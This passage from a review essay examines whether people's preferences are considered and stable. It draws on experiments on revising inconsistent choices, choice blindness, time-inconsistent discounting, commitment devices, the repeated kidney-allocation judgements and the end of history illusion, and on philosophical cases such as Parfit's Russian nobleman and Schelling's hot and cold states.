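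The computer also checked for cycles, in which a student preferred one plan to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. It let students rank these plans or tick a box to decline. Students went through both kinds of review twice in each session.

Participants who attended both sessions revised 46% of the inconsistencies and 73% of the cycles they saw. The table shows how often they broke the axioms, as a share of the times they could have.

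| Type of conflict | Before any review | End of second session |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers in different formats, overall | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Two-stage chances against the equivalent single chance | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| Having turned down a safe investment against not having had the option | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| Cycles | 38.1% | 5.3% |

The median student began with six inconsistencies and ended with one. A third ended with none, and about 15% still had more than five.

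Some students chose differently between two investments if they had given up a safe one to reach that choice. This conflict, shown in the third row of the table, did not become less common after students reviewed their answers. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that these students may really care about what they passed up. However, the usual theory of how a forgone payoff affects people predicts that they would then take more risks, and the students' choices shifted toward and away from risk about equally.

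When students explained a revision, they said 46% of the time that their first choice had been a mistake and 38% of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as signs that students accept the axiom. But the second explanation also fits a constructed preference, one that students formed while answering an hour of questions about pensions.

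Whether students gave the same answers in both sessions is a better test of whether they were discovering a settled preference. Among those who faced the same sums of money each time, 72.5% of initial choices and 77.7% of final ones matched across the two sessions. The improvement is real but small, and more than a fifth of the final answers still differed from those given a few weeks earlier. Some of these differences will be cases where a student had no strong preference. Even so, reviewing the answers improved consistency within a session far more than consistency between sessions.

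### Did the students become bolder?

When students revised a choice, they tended to move towards the riskier investment. Benjamin and colleagues nevertheless doubt that their attitude to risk changed. In their model, a student takes the safer option when

x + ε ≥ κ

Here x is the logarithm of the student's risk aversion, κ is the level at which someone would be indifferent between the two options, and ε is a random error that varies by question. The estimated average x is about −0.41. The lowest κ in the experiment was about 0.45, so a student with average risk aversion who made no errors would always take the risk.

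At the start, the errors had a standard deviation of about 2.6. By these figures, an average student facing the lowest κ would pick the safer option about 37% of the time, purely through error. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the variance of the errors fell by roughly 70% by the end of the second session, which brings the standard deviation to about 1.4. The same student would now pick the safer option about 27% of the time, so she would seem more willing to take risks even though x had not changed.

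This explanation depends on the model, which treats every departure from a standard form of risk aversion as an error. The fall in errors therefore shows that students' choices became more orderly, but not necessarily closer to what they want. The average could also have stayed the same because some students became more cautious while others became less so.

### Adopting a rule and then breaking it

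In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) showed participants the axioms as explicit rules, which the Cornell students never saw. The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, chose between lotteries paying up to $30. Before the lotteries, they decided for each rule whether to have it applied automatically or to choose for themselves. For instance, someone who adopted transitivity and picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. This is close to a meta-choice, because a person who adopts a rule is stating how they want to choose in every case it covers.

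Nielsen and Rehbeck found that about 85% of participants adopted each of six standard rules, such as choosing A over C if they prefer A to B and B to C. Only about 10% adopted the opposite rules, such as choosing C over A in the same case.

Participants then made 33 choices, many of which the researchers had picked because people tend to break the rules on them. Those who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. When participants' choices conflicted with a rule they had adopted, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the choices beside the rule and let them change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. They later ran a shorter version, focused on independence, online with 500 people. The table shows how often people chose each response, as a percentage of conflicts.

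| Rule that the choices broke | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules | 47 | 13 | 37 | 3 |
| Transitivity | 66 | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| Independence | 34 | 16 | 47 | 3 |
| All the opposite rules | 20 | 35 | 33 | 11 |
| Independence, online | 31 | 24 | 40 | 5 |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31 | 22 | 41 | 6 |

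Nielsen and Rehbeck found that when people resolved a conflict between a choice they had made and a standard rule, they usually kept the rule and changed the choice. They conclude that people's choices are often mistakes by their own standards. They did not design the experiment to show whether revised choices were more or less cautious, so it can't be compared with the Cornell result on risk aversion.

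More than a third of the conflicts remained, but participants may have left some alone because they were tired, not because they endorsed both sides. They left 31% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity and 40% at the last. That difference could be due to chance, but in another version of the experiment that gave people more conflicts, the figure rose from 33% to 65%.

The results are much better for transitivity than for independence, the axiom Savage and Allais disagreed about. The Cornell students seem more willing to accept independence, perhaps because Benjamin and colleagues split it into smaller steps that are easier to accept one at a time. Someone who accepts every step and still sides with Allais has another conflict to resolve, but neither team presented anyone with that conflict.

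### Pressure to look consistent

People may also revise because being shown a conflict between their answers feels like having a teacher point out an error. Benjamin and colleagues tried to allow for this by making about half of the pairs that students reviewed ones that already agreed. Students changed these only 1.9% of the time, so they weren't changing answers just because someone asked. But a student whose answers already match has nothing to be embarrassed about, so this control can't be used to measure how much embarrassment contributed to the other revisions.

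Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that some details may have added to the pressure. The screen told students they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other elsewhere, and each option kept the same letters in every format, which hinted that certain answers were supposed to match. Students rarely said they had revised an answer to please the experimenters, though people who do this may not admit it or even know it.

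The conflict that students refused to give up is more reassuring, because they should have removed it too if they only wanted to look consistent. Wanting to look consistent within a session also wouldn't explain why their final answers matched better across sessions, though only by about five points.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite rules are a stronger control because they also create a conflict that people could feel awkward about. When people in the laboratory resolved a conflict between their choices and a standard rule, they changed the choices 79% of the time, compared with 36% for the opposite rules, so they were responding to what the rule required. Still, 36% is high for rules designed to be unappealing, and it gives a rough idea of how often people change their choices just to match a rule they have adopted.

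The control supports Nielsen and Rehbeck's conclusion for transitivity. Participants' choices conflicted with the opposite of transitivity 22 times, and no participant kept that opposite rule and changed their choices to fit it. But the control comes close to undermining the conclusion for independence, because the online participants changed their choices to fit independence 31% of the time, the same rate as for its opposite.

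Nielsen and Rehbeck think online participants paid less attention, which would make any difference harder to detect. But they also tested whether these participants could resist tempting wrong answers. Below-average scorers were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it, while above-average scorers did the two about equally often. If people came to accept independence by reflecting on it, one would expect the better scorers to favour it more.

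A more direct test would be to tell people that two of their choices conflict when they do not, and count how many revise them anyway. Benjamin and colleagues suggest similar experiments, in which options that really differ would carry the same label. They also suggest asking people whether they want to change a revised choice back.

### Philosophers who reflect unprompted

Outside a laboratory, people usually have to find conflicts between their answers by reflection, without a computer's help. Professional philosophers should be unusually good at this. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and other academics moral puzzles about sacrificing one person to save several, and varied the order of the cases. They also used a version of the disease problem with its two wordings. They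 asked both groups for moral judgements and choices, not whether they approved of their own desires.

The order and wording of the cases affected philosophers as much as they affected the other academics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering, and encouraged them to think about variants of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects. Philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue, or said they already had a stable opinion about it, were no less affected.

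In an earlier study from 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases also affected which general moral principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is a problem for the idea that people can correct their reactions to particular cases by consulting their principles, since the order affected those principles too.

A short enforced pause is a poor substitute for the months a philosopher might spend on a problem, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not confront anyone with a conflict between their answers. Other experiments suggest a more demanding exercise can help. Benjamin and colleagues describe research in which people wrote down their reasons before choosing between gambles worded in different ways. Writing down reasons removed the effect of wording in one experiment but only reduced it in three others. When people see both wordings of a medical or disease problem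 at once, the share who gamble falls between the shares for each wording alone, but this doesn't show which of the original answers a particular person would stand by.

### Defending an answer one never gave

Asking people for reasons also carries a risk, because they may justify a choice they did not make. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation, but on some trials they used sleight of hand to give people the face they had rejected. People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed one, they explained why they had chosen the rejected face, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only that face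 had. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) extended the method to moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. People rated how much they agreed with statements on a paper form. The researchers had rigged the form so that two of the statements later reversed their meaning while the ratings stayed the same. When the researchers asked people to discuss their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view, and many argued for it.

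These people gave considered approval to a position, with reasons, minutes after rejecting it. A persuasive explanation is therefore weak evidence that someone held a view before they had to explain it. The same doubt applies to the Cornell students who said their first choice had been a mistake. They may have been reporting an error or making sense of the answer now in front of them. However, some people in the moral survey presumably went along with a statement out of politeness or inattention, and a substantial minority noticed both reversals.

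Psychologists have also reported that a choice can change what people like afterwards, even when experimenters secretly assigned the choice at random. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) object that this research relies on deception and on imaginary choices between vaguely described things, such as holiday destinations identified only by name. The studies also typically measure how much people say they like the options instead of what they choose next.

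They designed and preregistered an experiment without these problems. People in Britain chose between lotteries for real money. In the first choice, the researchers randomly paired a target lottery with one that was either plainly better or plainly worse. Anyone who prefers more money to less would reject the target in the first case and choose it in the second, and would learn nothing about their own tastes. In the next choice, the target appeared beside a new lottery that was better in some respects and worse in others. If people come to like what they have chosen, they should have picked the target more often after choosing it than after rejecting it. They picked it almost equally often in both cases, and about as often as in a baseline measurement.

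This result doesn't contradict choice blindness. The lotteries had stated odds and prizes, and the first choice was so obvious that nobody had to find a reason for it. Moral opinions and attitudes to one's own desires are much vaguer, and people often work them out while explaining them, so choice blindness is probably the better guide to endorsement. The result does suggest that in the studies by Benjamin, Nielsen and their colleagues, which also used lotteries, making the earlier choices probably didn't change what participants preferred. If those experiments did create some of the preferences they recorded, the more likely cause is that the researchers showed people a conflict and asked them to deal with it.

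## How do endorsements change as time passes?

Even after the Cornell students had reviewed their investment choices, many of their answers differed between sessions a few weeks apart, although the questions were worded the same. Either something changed during those weeks, or the answers were never firm.

A person's answer can change over days or over years. A choice can reverse within days because a reward has come closer. Someone may also weigh the same considerations differently on Monday and Thursday, and over ten years she may come to care about different things. Nearly all the research on this measures choices, moral judgements or predictions, so it provides mostly indirect evidence about endorsement.

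### As a reward gets closer

People generally value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Hyperbolic discounting is one description of how the value falls:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose a woman can have $50 on a certain day or $100 three days after that, and her k is 1 per day. (This makes her wildly impatient, since $100 tomorrow is worth only $50 to her today, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.)

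| Days until the $50 | Value of the $50 now | Value of the $100 now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4.55 | $7.14 |
| 2 | $16.67 | $16.67 |
| 1 | $25.00 | $20.00 |
| 0 | $50.00 | $25.00 |

She prefers the $100 until the $50 is two days away. At that point she is indifferent, and after that she prefers the $50. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) gives a milder example, in which someone takes $1 today over $1.10 tomorrow but would wait the extra day if the payments were a year away.

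Exponential discounting, V = A × γ^D, never produces such a flip, because three extra days always multiply the value by the same factor, γ³. It is the only form of discounting that guarantees consistency over time, according to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024). With any other form, the best plan ten days ahead may not be the best plan on the day, so it is ambiguous which plan is better.

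The formula describes only what the woman will choose, and her k would be the same whether or not she approved of the choice.

### Impatience or a change of mind?

Economists often test for hyperbolic discounting in a single sitting. They ask people how much extra they would want for waiting a week starting today, and how much for waiting a week starting next month. If someone wants more for the wait that starts today, they usually infer that she will abandon her patient plans when next month arrives.

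That inference needs an extra assumption, as Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, pointed out. He distinguishes three properties:

- **Stationarity:** at any one moment, the ranking of two payments depends on their sizes and the gap between them, and not on how far away they both are.
- **Time invariance:** the person judges payments in the same way on different dates, as long as the delays are the same.
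- **Time consistency:** the ranking of two payments due on particular dates stays the same as those dates approach.

Any two of time invariance, stationarity and time consistency imply the third. Suppose a student is indifferent today between $100 now and $103 in a week. If her preferences are time invariant, then in week 4 she will be indifferent between $100 that day and $103 in week 5. If they are also stationary, she is already indifferent between those two payments today. Her view of them is therefore the same today and in week 4, so her preferences are time consistent.

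The woman with a k of 1 is time invariant because her k, and so her attitude to waiting, never changes. Her choice flips only because her preferences are not stationary. Someone else might switch from the $100 to the $50 because she had become less willing to wait in general, which would be a failure of time invariance.

To measure all three properties, Halevy had first-year students at the University of British Columbia choose between $100 and various sums a week later. This gave him the smallest later payment each student would accept. He obtained three such amounts from each of them:

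- X, for waiting a week from the day of the first session
- Y, also stated at the first session, for waiting from week 4 to week 5
- Z, stated in week 4, for waiting from that day to week 5

Stationarity requires X = Y, time invariance requires X = Z, and time consistency requires Y = Z. A second experiment used weeks 5 and 6 instead.

| Amounts that matched | Main experiment (117 students) | Second experiment (59 students) |
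|---|---|---|
| All three | 35% | 37% |
| X and Z only | 10% | 10% |
| X and Y only | 21% | 20% |
| Y and Z only | 13% | 5% |
| None | 21% | 27% |

About a fifth of the students gave stationary answers at the first session but later changed their minds. An experiment with only one session would have classed them as consistent.

Under a fixed hyperbolic curve, X and Z should match and Y should be lower. Only three students in the main experiment and five in the second fitted this pattern, but the lists were too coarse to detect mild cases. The average X in the main experiment was $103.68, which implies a k of about 0.005 per day. A student with that k would ask for about $103.21 to wait from week 4 to week 5. The later payments rose in steps of $1, so many such students would have given three matching answers.

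The students who changed their minds may have done so because their circumstances changed rather than their values. In the main experiment, 25 students took every immediate payment on one of the lists, and only four of them were time invariant. Halevy suggests that some were short of cash on one of the two dates. A student might, for example, have needed the money for rent.

Some of the changes may also be random. Of the 61 students in the main experiment whose choices were inconsistent over time, 37 became less patient than they had planned to be. That is not significantly different from the half expected if changes were equally likely in either direction. Halevy didn't ask the same question twice in one session, so it is hard to tell how much the answers would have varied even if no time had passed.

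### Paying to be held to a plan

Ten days before the $50 is due, the $100 is worth about $2.60 more than the $50 to the woman choosing between them. If she foresees that she will switch to the $50, she should be willing to pay up to that much for a commitment device that prevents it. If she doesn't foresee the switch, she will see no reason to pay. So economists have often treated demand for these devices as a sign that people know they will not do what they now want.

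Carrera, Royer and colleagues tested that interpretation in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019) with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. They offered each person a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times over the next four weeks. The conditional payment is never larger, so the main reason to choose it is to make oneself go. When it required 8 visits, 64% chose it, compared with 49% for 12 visits and 32% for 16.

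In the gym study that Suchy and Toussaert cite, the researchers also offered people $80 on condition that they went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted, and people who accepted a contract to go more were also more likely to accept one to go less. The researchers checked whether people had confused the two offers or stopped paying attention, and concluded that neither explained the result. They think many people misjudge what a contract is worth to them.

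They had a better measure of what people wanted from themselves. Someone who expects to go to the gym eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she would pay $10, the other $2 is the value she places on the incentive getting her to the gym more often. On average, members valued each additional visit by their future selves at between $1.78 and $3.00. This is close to a meta-choice, because it puts a price on how people want themselves to behave. People who gave higher values were no more likely to accept the contracts.

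Before making their choices, some members saw their own past attendance and learned that people at this gym tended to overestimate how often they would go. This information raised the value they placed on changing their own behaviour, but made them less likely to accept a contract to go more often. They may have realised they would probably miss the target and lose the $80.

Carrera and colleagues also estimated how much members undervalued the future. In their model, a person multiplies the value of anything not immediate by β, so a β of 1 means no special weight on the present. The average β was 0.55, but members behaved as if they expected their future selves to have a β of 0.84, so they anticipated only about a third of their bias toward the present. The model implies that the contracts left the people who took them worse off by the equivalent of $8 to $19 each on average, although members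 did make about 3.5 more visits over the four weeks when the researchers gave them the 12-visit incentive.

*When Commitment Fails* reports a similar problem with savings. Low-income bank customers could open an account for which they chose their own savings plan and penalty for missing payments. The offer raised average savings considerably, but 55% of those who opened an account defaulted and lost money. The paper suggests that they chose penalties too small to overcome their lack of self-control. Someone who accepts a commitment device may therefore endorse its aim but misjudge their own weakness, or may have no clear aim.

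### Judging the same patients again

Discounting is less of a complication in moral judgements about strangers, because the people judging have no reward of their own to look forward to. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani et al., 2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

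One study analysed answers from 19 people and another analysed answers from 52. In the larger study, people almost always gave the same answer when one patient had a clearly stronger claim. On three pairs of patients that divided participants, people gave their own more common answer 86 to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 were consistent on all six pairs.

Misclicks can't explain much of this. Participants in the larger study were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer. For one pair of patients, these departures took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer. Participants changed their answers most when their other choices suggested that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority.

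These judgements are moral but not very reflective, since participants took a median of about six seconds to answer a repeated pair. They also concern other people's medical treatment, so they do not show whether participants approved of their own desires.

Boerstler and colleagues then trained a statistical model on each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction for 80% of the pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. The researchers were surprised that the difference was so small.

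That comparison makes people look less consistent than they are. The models used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, but those used to compare a person's own sessions were fitted to only one session each. The researchers also trained models on the answers of an imaginary participant who always followed fixed rules, and those models agreed with each other only 89% of the time. So roughly half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions might come from fitting models to so few answers.

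### Noise or a change of view?

The research group followed up with a much larger study. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, analysed 404 people who had completed between three and five sessions of the kidney task. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers defined a person's response stability for each of these pairs as

response stability = (times they chose their more common answer) / (times they saw the pair)

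Someone who sees a pair ten times and chooses the same patient eight times has a response stability of 0.8. This measure makes people seem steadier than they are, because two of those ten answers picked at random would differ 36% of the time. Someone who tossed a coin every time would still score about 0.62 on average.

On average, people departed from their more common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. Answers were most stable for the easiest pairs, in which one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. They were less stable when the patients were more evenly matched and when people took more features into account. Slower answers were also slightly less stable, which suggests that people change their minds about cases they find hard rather than cases they rush.

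The researchers also wanted to know whether people were changing their whole way of deciding. They trained a model on each session's answers and had the models for two sessions predict choices for 10,000 random pairs. They then calculated

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is 0.35 / 0.5, or 0.7. Identical predictions score 1. Scores were somewhat lower for sessions further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

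Keswani and colleagues divided people at the median of each measure and found three patterns of change:

- People with stable answers tended to rely more and more on the feature that mattered most to them.
- People with unstable answers but stable models kept weighing many features in much the same way, and seem to have decided close cases differently on different occasions.
- People who were unstable on both measures appeared to change how much weight they gave each feature from one session to the next.

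The researchers acknowledge that the last group may have answered partly at random, which is hard to rule out. If someone applies a fixed policy carelessly, each set of 60 answers will produce a slightly different model. The researchers' measure of reweighting also adds up the changes between sessions, so it can only go up.

The models' errors in predicting later answers give some evidence that people's answers really changed. One common type of model, trained on a single person's choices, had an error rate 0.16 higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. Random answers alone could explain that gap. But in three of the four tests, errors for the least stable people also became more common as more time passed since the model was trained. Purely random answers would be as hard to predict the next day as a week later. However, the trend could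 also appear if people paid less attention in later sessions.

The pattern among the stable people is ambiguous in another way. Someone who considers fewer features by the fifth session may be tired, in which case her earlier answers are more considered, or she may have worked out what she cares about, in which case her later answers are more considered. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and recommend collecting people's reasons as well. Choice blindness is a problem for this remedy because people can readily give reasons for a choice they never made.

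People's judgements of AI systems' answers also change within days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers three days apart and preferred the same one 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% when they had initially called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at cases in which a person had given identical content different scores. They attributed 57% of these to content that gave people no plausible basis for a stable preference, such as a reply to "Hello". They classed another 32% as constructed preferences. For example, one person scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and 54, and people can reasonably approach that question in more than one way.

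*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that developers should also collect people's judgements of an AI system's answer after they have acted on it. These judgements could well be better, but a person who lowers her rating of some advice because it failed has learned something new, and her standards may not have changed.

### From one year to the next

Over longer periods, people's circumstances also change, which makes it harder to isolate a change in what they value. Meier and Sprenger, in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, had unusually good information on participants' circumstances because they ran their experiment at a free tax-preparation centre in Boston and were allowed to see participants' tax records. In 2007 and again in 2008, visitors made 22 choices between $50 and a smaller, earlier payment. One person in ten received what they had chosen.

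The overall pattern of choices was indistinguishable between the two years, though individuals could still have changed a good deal. Only 203 people gave usable answers both times. Their answers had a correlation of about 0.5, and 43% switched from the earlier payment to the later one at the same point in both years. Changes in income, employment or family did not predict whose choices would change. The researchers think much of the remaining instability may be error.

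Willingness to wait for money reflects only a small part of what people value. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) studied values more directly. The researchers recruited 2,717 adults through a French television programme's website and asked how important each of ten basic values, such as success and security, was to them. Participants then answered either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years. At every age, people predicted less change over the next decade than people ten years older remembered from the past decade. The researchers found the same pattern for personality and for preferences such as favourite music, and called it the end of history illusion.

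The study of values did not follow anyone over time, so participants may have predicted their future change correctly and exaggerated their past change. Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, objected to this reliance on memory. For personality, Quoidbach and colleagues could compare their results with a survey that had tested 3,808 Americans twice, about nine years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, the Americans scored 0.52. The French participants' recollections implied almost the same amount of change (0.51), and their predictions implied less (0.65). There was no such comparison for values.

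The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a more basic objection, which *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains with an example. A man scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion and expects to change by 15 points over ten years, but doesn't know in which direction. His best prediction is the average of 35 and 65, which is 50, so he seems to predict no change even though he expects to change by 15 points.

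Quoidbach and colleagues partly answer this. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed and would change as a person, without specifying a direction, and found the same gap. In the study of preferences, the result was still significant when the researchers used the original answers, which ran from "certainly the same" to "certainly different". This range left room for doubt, which matters because someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that she will have a different best friend in ten years may still answer that it will be the same one.

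Later researchers tested the illusion on life satisfaction, which the same American survey had recorded three times over about 20 years. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) found that people had underestimated how much their satisfaction would change. A reply, *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020), found that only 36% of people had done so, while 38% were accurate to within a point and 26% had expected too much change.

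Both teams are right about the data, and they agree that the average gap is small. On a scale from 0 to 10, people expected their satisfaction to change by 0.82 points on average, but it changed by 0.97. Ellenberg's objection applies here too, because people gave a single best guess. Response instability could also widen the gap. People gave their current rating and their prediction in the same survey, but the researchers measured actual change by comparing surveys taken years apart, and answers would differ somewhat between those surveys even if nobody's satisfaction had changed. The illusion may be real, but it is probably weaker than the original paper suggested. It is also a mistaken prediction, which people can make without disapproving of who they will become.

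### The Russian nobleman

Some people predict that their values will change and dread it. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he no longer exists and that the man asking is only his later self. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

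The document is a commitment device, but it serves a different purpose from the gym contracts. Parfit contrasts it with asking a friend never to give you a cigarette, even if you beg. The friend can ignore the begging because addiction clouds a person's judgement. Parfit supposes that nothing clouds the older Russian's judgement. He has considered the matter and no longer wants to give away his land, so his earlier and later endorsements conflict, though neither is a lapse.

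Parfit thinks the wife may reasonably feel that she made her promise to someone who is no longer there to release her from it. This rests on his view of personal identity, in which a person's survival consists of psychological connections of varying strength, such as memories, intentions and lasting character traits. When few connections remain, it can be more accurate to speak of successive selves, much as historians divide a country's history into periods.

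In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) replied that this reasoning undermines the young man's plan. Parfit also holds that nobody can bind another person by a promise, and if the older man is a different self, the younger one had no right to give away the older man's inheritance. The wife will have changed over those 20 years too, so she may no longer be bound by what she promised. And if the husband's change is like a death, she is arguably his widow, so nobody could revoke the document.

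Beck also points out that a man who loses his socialism keeps many of his memories, projects and character traits. This seems the most damaging objection, because it applies to nearly every real change of values. The wife married the whole man and not just his politics, so his older self should keep some right to release her from her promise. Parfit's view allows for this, since it makes identity a matter of degree, but it leaves open how much of a person has to change before their earlier endorsement belongs to someone else.

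### Choices that change the chooser

The Russian knows what he is afraid of becoming. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices where people cannot know in advance who they will become, such as whether to have a first child. Becoming a parent can be both what she calls epistemically transformative, meaning that a person can learn what it is like only by experiencing it, and personally transformative, meaning that it changes what they care about most.

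Paul argues that this defeats the usual way of making a big decision, which is to imagine each outcome and choose the one you would value most. Someone who has never had a child cannot imagine having one well enough to value it. The experience may also replace the preferences she would use to judge it. A woman who doesn't want children might be very glad to have had one, and she might be just as content if she never did.

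Parents' reports are useful evidence about how people tend to feel after having a child, but parenthood has already changed the people who give them. If having a child makes people approve of having had one, their approval is no more independent of the choice than that of an addict who has come to welcome his craving. Paul also thinks that someone who relied only on such reports would leave her own point of view out of one of the most personal decisions of her life. She suggests asking instead whether one wants to discover what life as a parent would be like and who one would become. A person can endorse that discovery in advance, but without knowing whether she will endorse the result.

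## Which state's endorsement should count?

The Russian nobleman's wife has to choose between the wish her husband held as a young man and the one he holds in middle age. Doctors and families often face a similar choice over days or hours. Consider a man in treatment for heroin addiction who refuses the drug on 26 days of the month and wants it on the other four, when he is craving. Suppose the craving changes what he endorses as well as what he desires, so that on those four days he thinks taking heroin is the right thing to do. (Unlike Frankfurt's unwilling addict, he then has two endorsements that conflict.)

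Most changes of preference don't raise this problem. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a traveller who knows he will want to watch a film on television that night. Normally he would plan for this by making sure his hotel room had a television. But he might instead ask for a room without one, to stop himself from watching. Schelling says that people who do this act as if two selves took turns in command, though he prefers not to say whether there really are two. Other economists and philosophers also use "self" loosely, to mean the preferences a person has in one kind of state.

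### The argument for the cold state

Most people would probably side with the heroin patient's calm refusals. One argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. Hot states narrow a person's attention to a few considerations.
2. People who attend more widely take in more of what matters to them.
3. A verdict that takes in more of what matters to a person has more authority over what they should do.
4. So when a person's hot and cold endorsements conflict, the cold one should count.

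Schelling illustrates the first premise by comparing a person's preferences to a map. For someone half asleep, part of the map is dark. For someone exhilarated, the whole map is lit, but some places are so bright that the effect is much the same. A patient with a craving may think about relief and little else, but on a calm day he can also think about his job and his daughter. On this account, the cold state has authority because a calm person can consider more, whereas Watson's definition of values gave it authority by stipulation.

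However, some people in hot states see their situation clearly. Schelling describes an early film of *Moby Dick* in which three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith burns the stump of his leg with a hot iron to close the wound. Ahab begs them not to. Until the iron touches him, he knows exactly what is about to happen and what an untreated wound would do to him. Nearly everyone thinks the sailors were right to ignore him, but narrow attention can't be the reason.

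Calm people can also miss a great deal. Schelling mentions a drowsy person freezing to death in the woods, who feels no cold and asks to be left alone. They have no craving, pain or strong emotion, yet nobody would defer to the request. The first premise is therefore true of many cravings but not of hot states in general.

The second premise has a different weakness. A calm patient can remember that he has cravings, but experiments on the empathy gap suggest that he will underestimate how strong they are. He considers more than he would while craving, but misjudges one of the most important considerations.

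Emotion can also make people aware of things their considered views leave out. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, describe Jim, a character loosely modelled on Huckleberry Finn. Jim lives among racists and believes, as they do, that he ought to favour his own race. But he sometimes feels drawn to treat people equally, and sometimes acts on that feeling, though he wishes it would go away. If other people's interests matter to Jim at all, his feelings reflect something that his considered view omits.

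The third premise is the hardest to defend, because someone can notice a consideration without giving it the right weight. Schelling first thought Ahab was an easy case, since in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards. He then began to wonder what that proved, because nobody was about to burn him and he was speaking "with a fearlessness that makes my decision suspect". He imagines recovering, thanking his rescuers and then learning that his other leg needs the same treatment. He asks whether he should take back his thanks, in case they think he wants it done again.

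Schelling tentatively concludes that he cannot tell whether an hour of extreme pain is more than life is worth. The Ahab who begs and the Ahab who recovers are like two people, and many economists think one person's suffering cannot be measured against another's benefit. Schelling says he sides with the Ahab who wants to live without comparing the two. Whenever he tries to compare them honestly, he finds himself giving in to the pain.

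He may be too pessimistic about less extreme cases. The heroin patient has been in both states many times, while Ahab has presumably had a leg cauterised only once. If the patient made notes during his cravings and read them on a calm day, his judgment would account for both states better than one based on either state alone. The argument supports following whichever endorsement takes the most into account and weighs it most accurately. That endorsement will often come from a cold state, but this alone won't give it authority.

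### Cowen's defence of impulse

In *Self-Constraint Versus Self-Liberation*, the economist Tyler Cowen (1991) thinks writers on self-control have been too quick to side with restraint. Many of them contrast a rational long-run self with an irrational short-run one. Cowen calls them the rule-oriented self and the impulsive self, to avoid prejudging which should win. The rule-oriented self consists of the preferences that impose regularity on a person's behaviour, and the impulsive self consists of those that favour spontaneity.

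One reason for siding with restraint is that only the restrained self seems to plan. Schelling reports the philosopher Jon Elster's suggestion that this is a basis for deciding which self is authentic. The self that wants to stop drinking makes arrangements to constrain the other, which thinks only of the next drink. Cowen replies with an example from Robert Merton's study of a radio appeal for American war bonds. Some listeners telephoned at once to commit themselves before they had second thoughts, so the impulsive self was constraining the cautious one. The planned lapses that Levy describes also suggest that planning is a poor test of authenticity.

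Cowen also argues that the rule-oriented self can be too strong. Immanuel Kant ordered his servant to wake him at five every morning, however much he pleaded to sleep longer. Kant also controlled his evening walk so that he would neither perspire nor breathe through his mouth. His biographer thought that these rules came from a "painful anxiety" and eventually left no room for spontaneity. Cowen thinks such people focus so hard on a goal that they overlook what they give up through their discipline.

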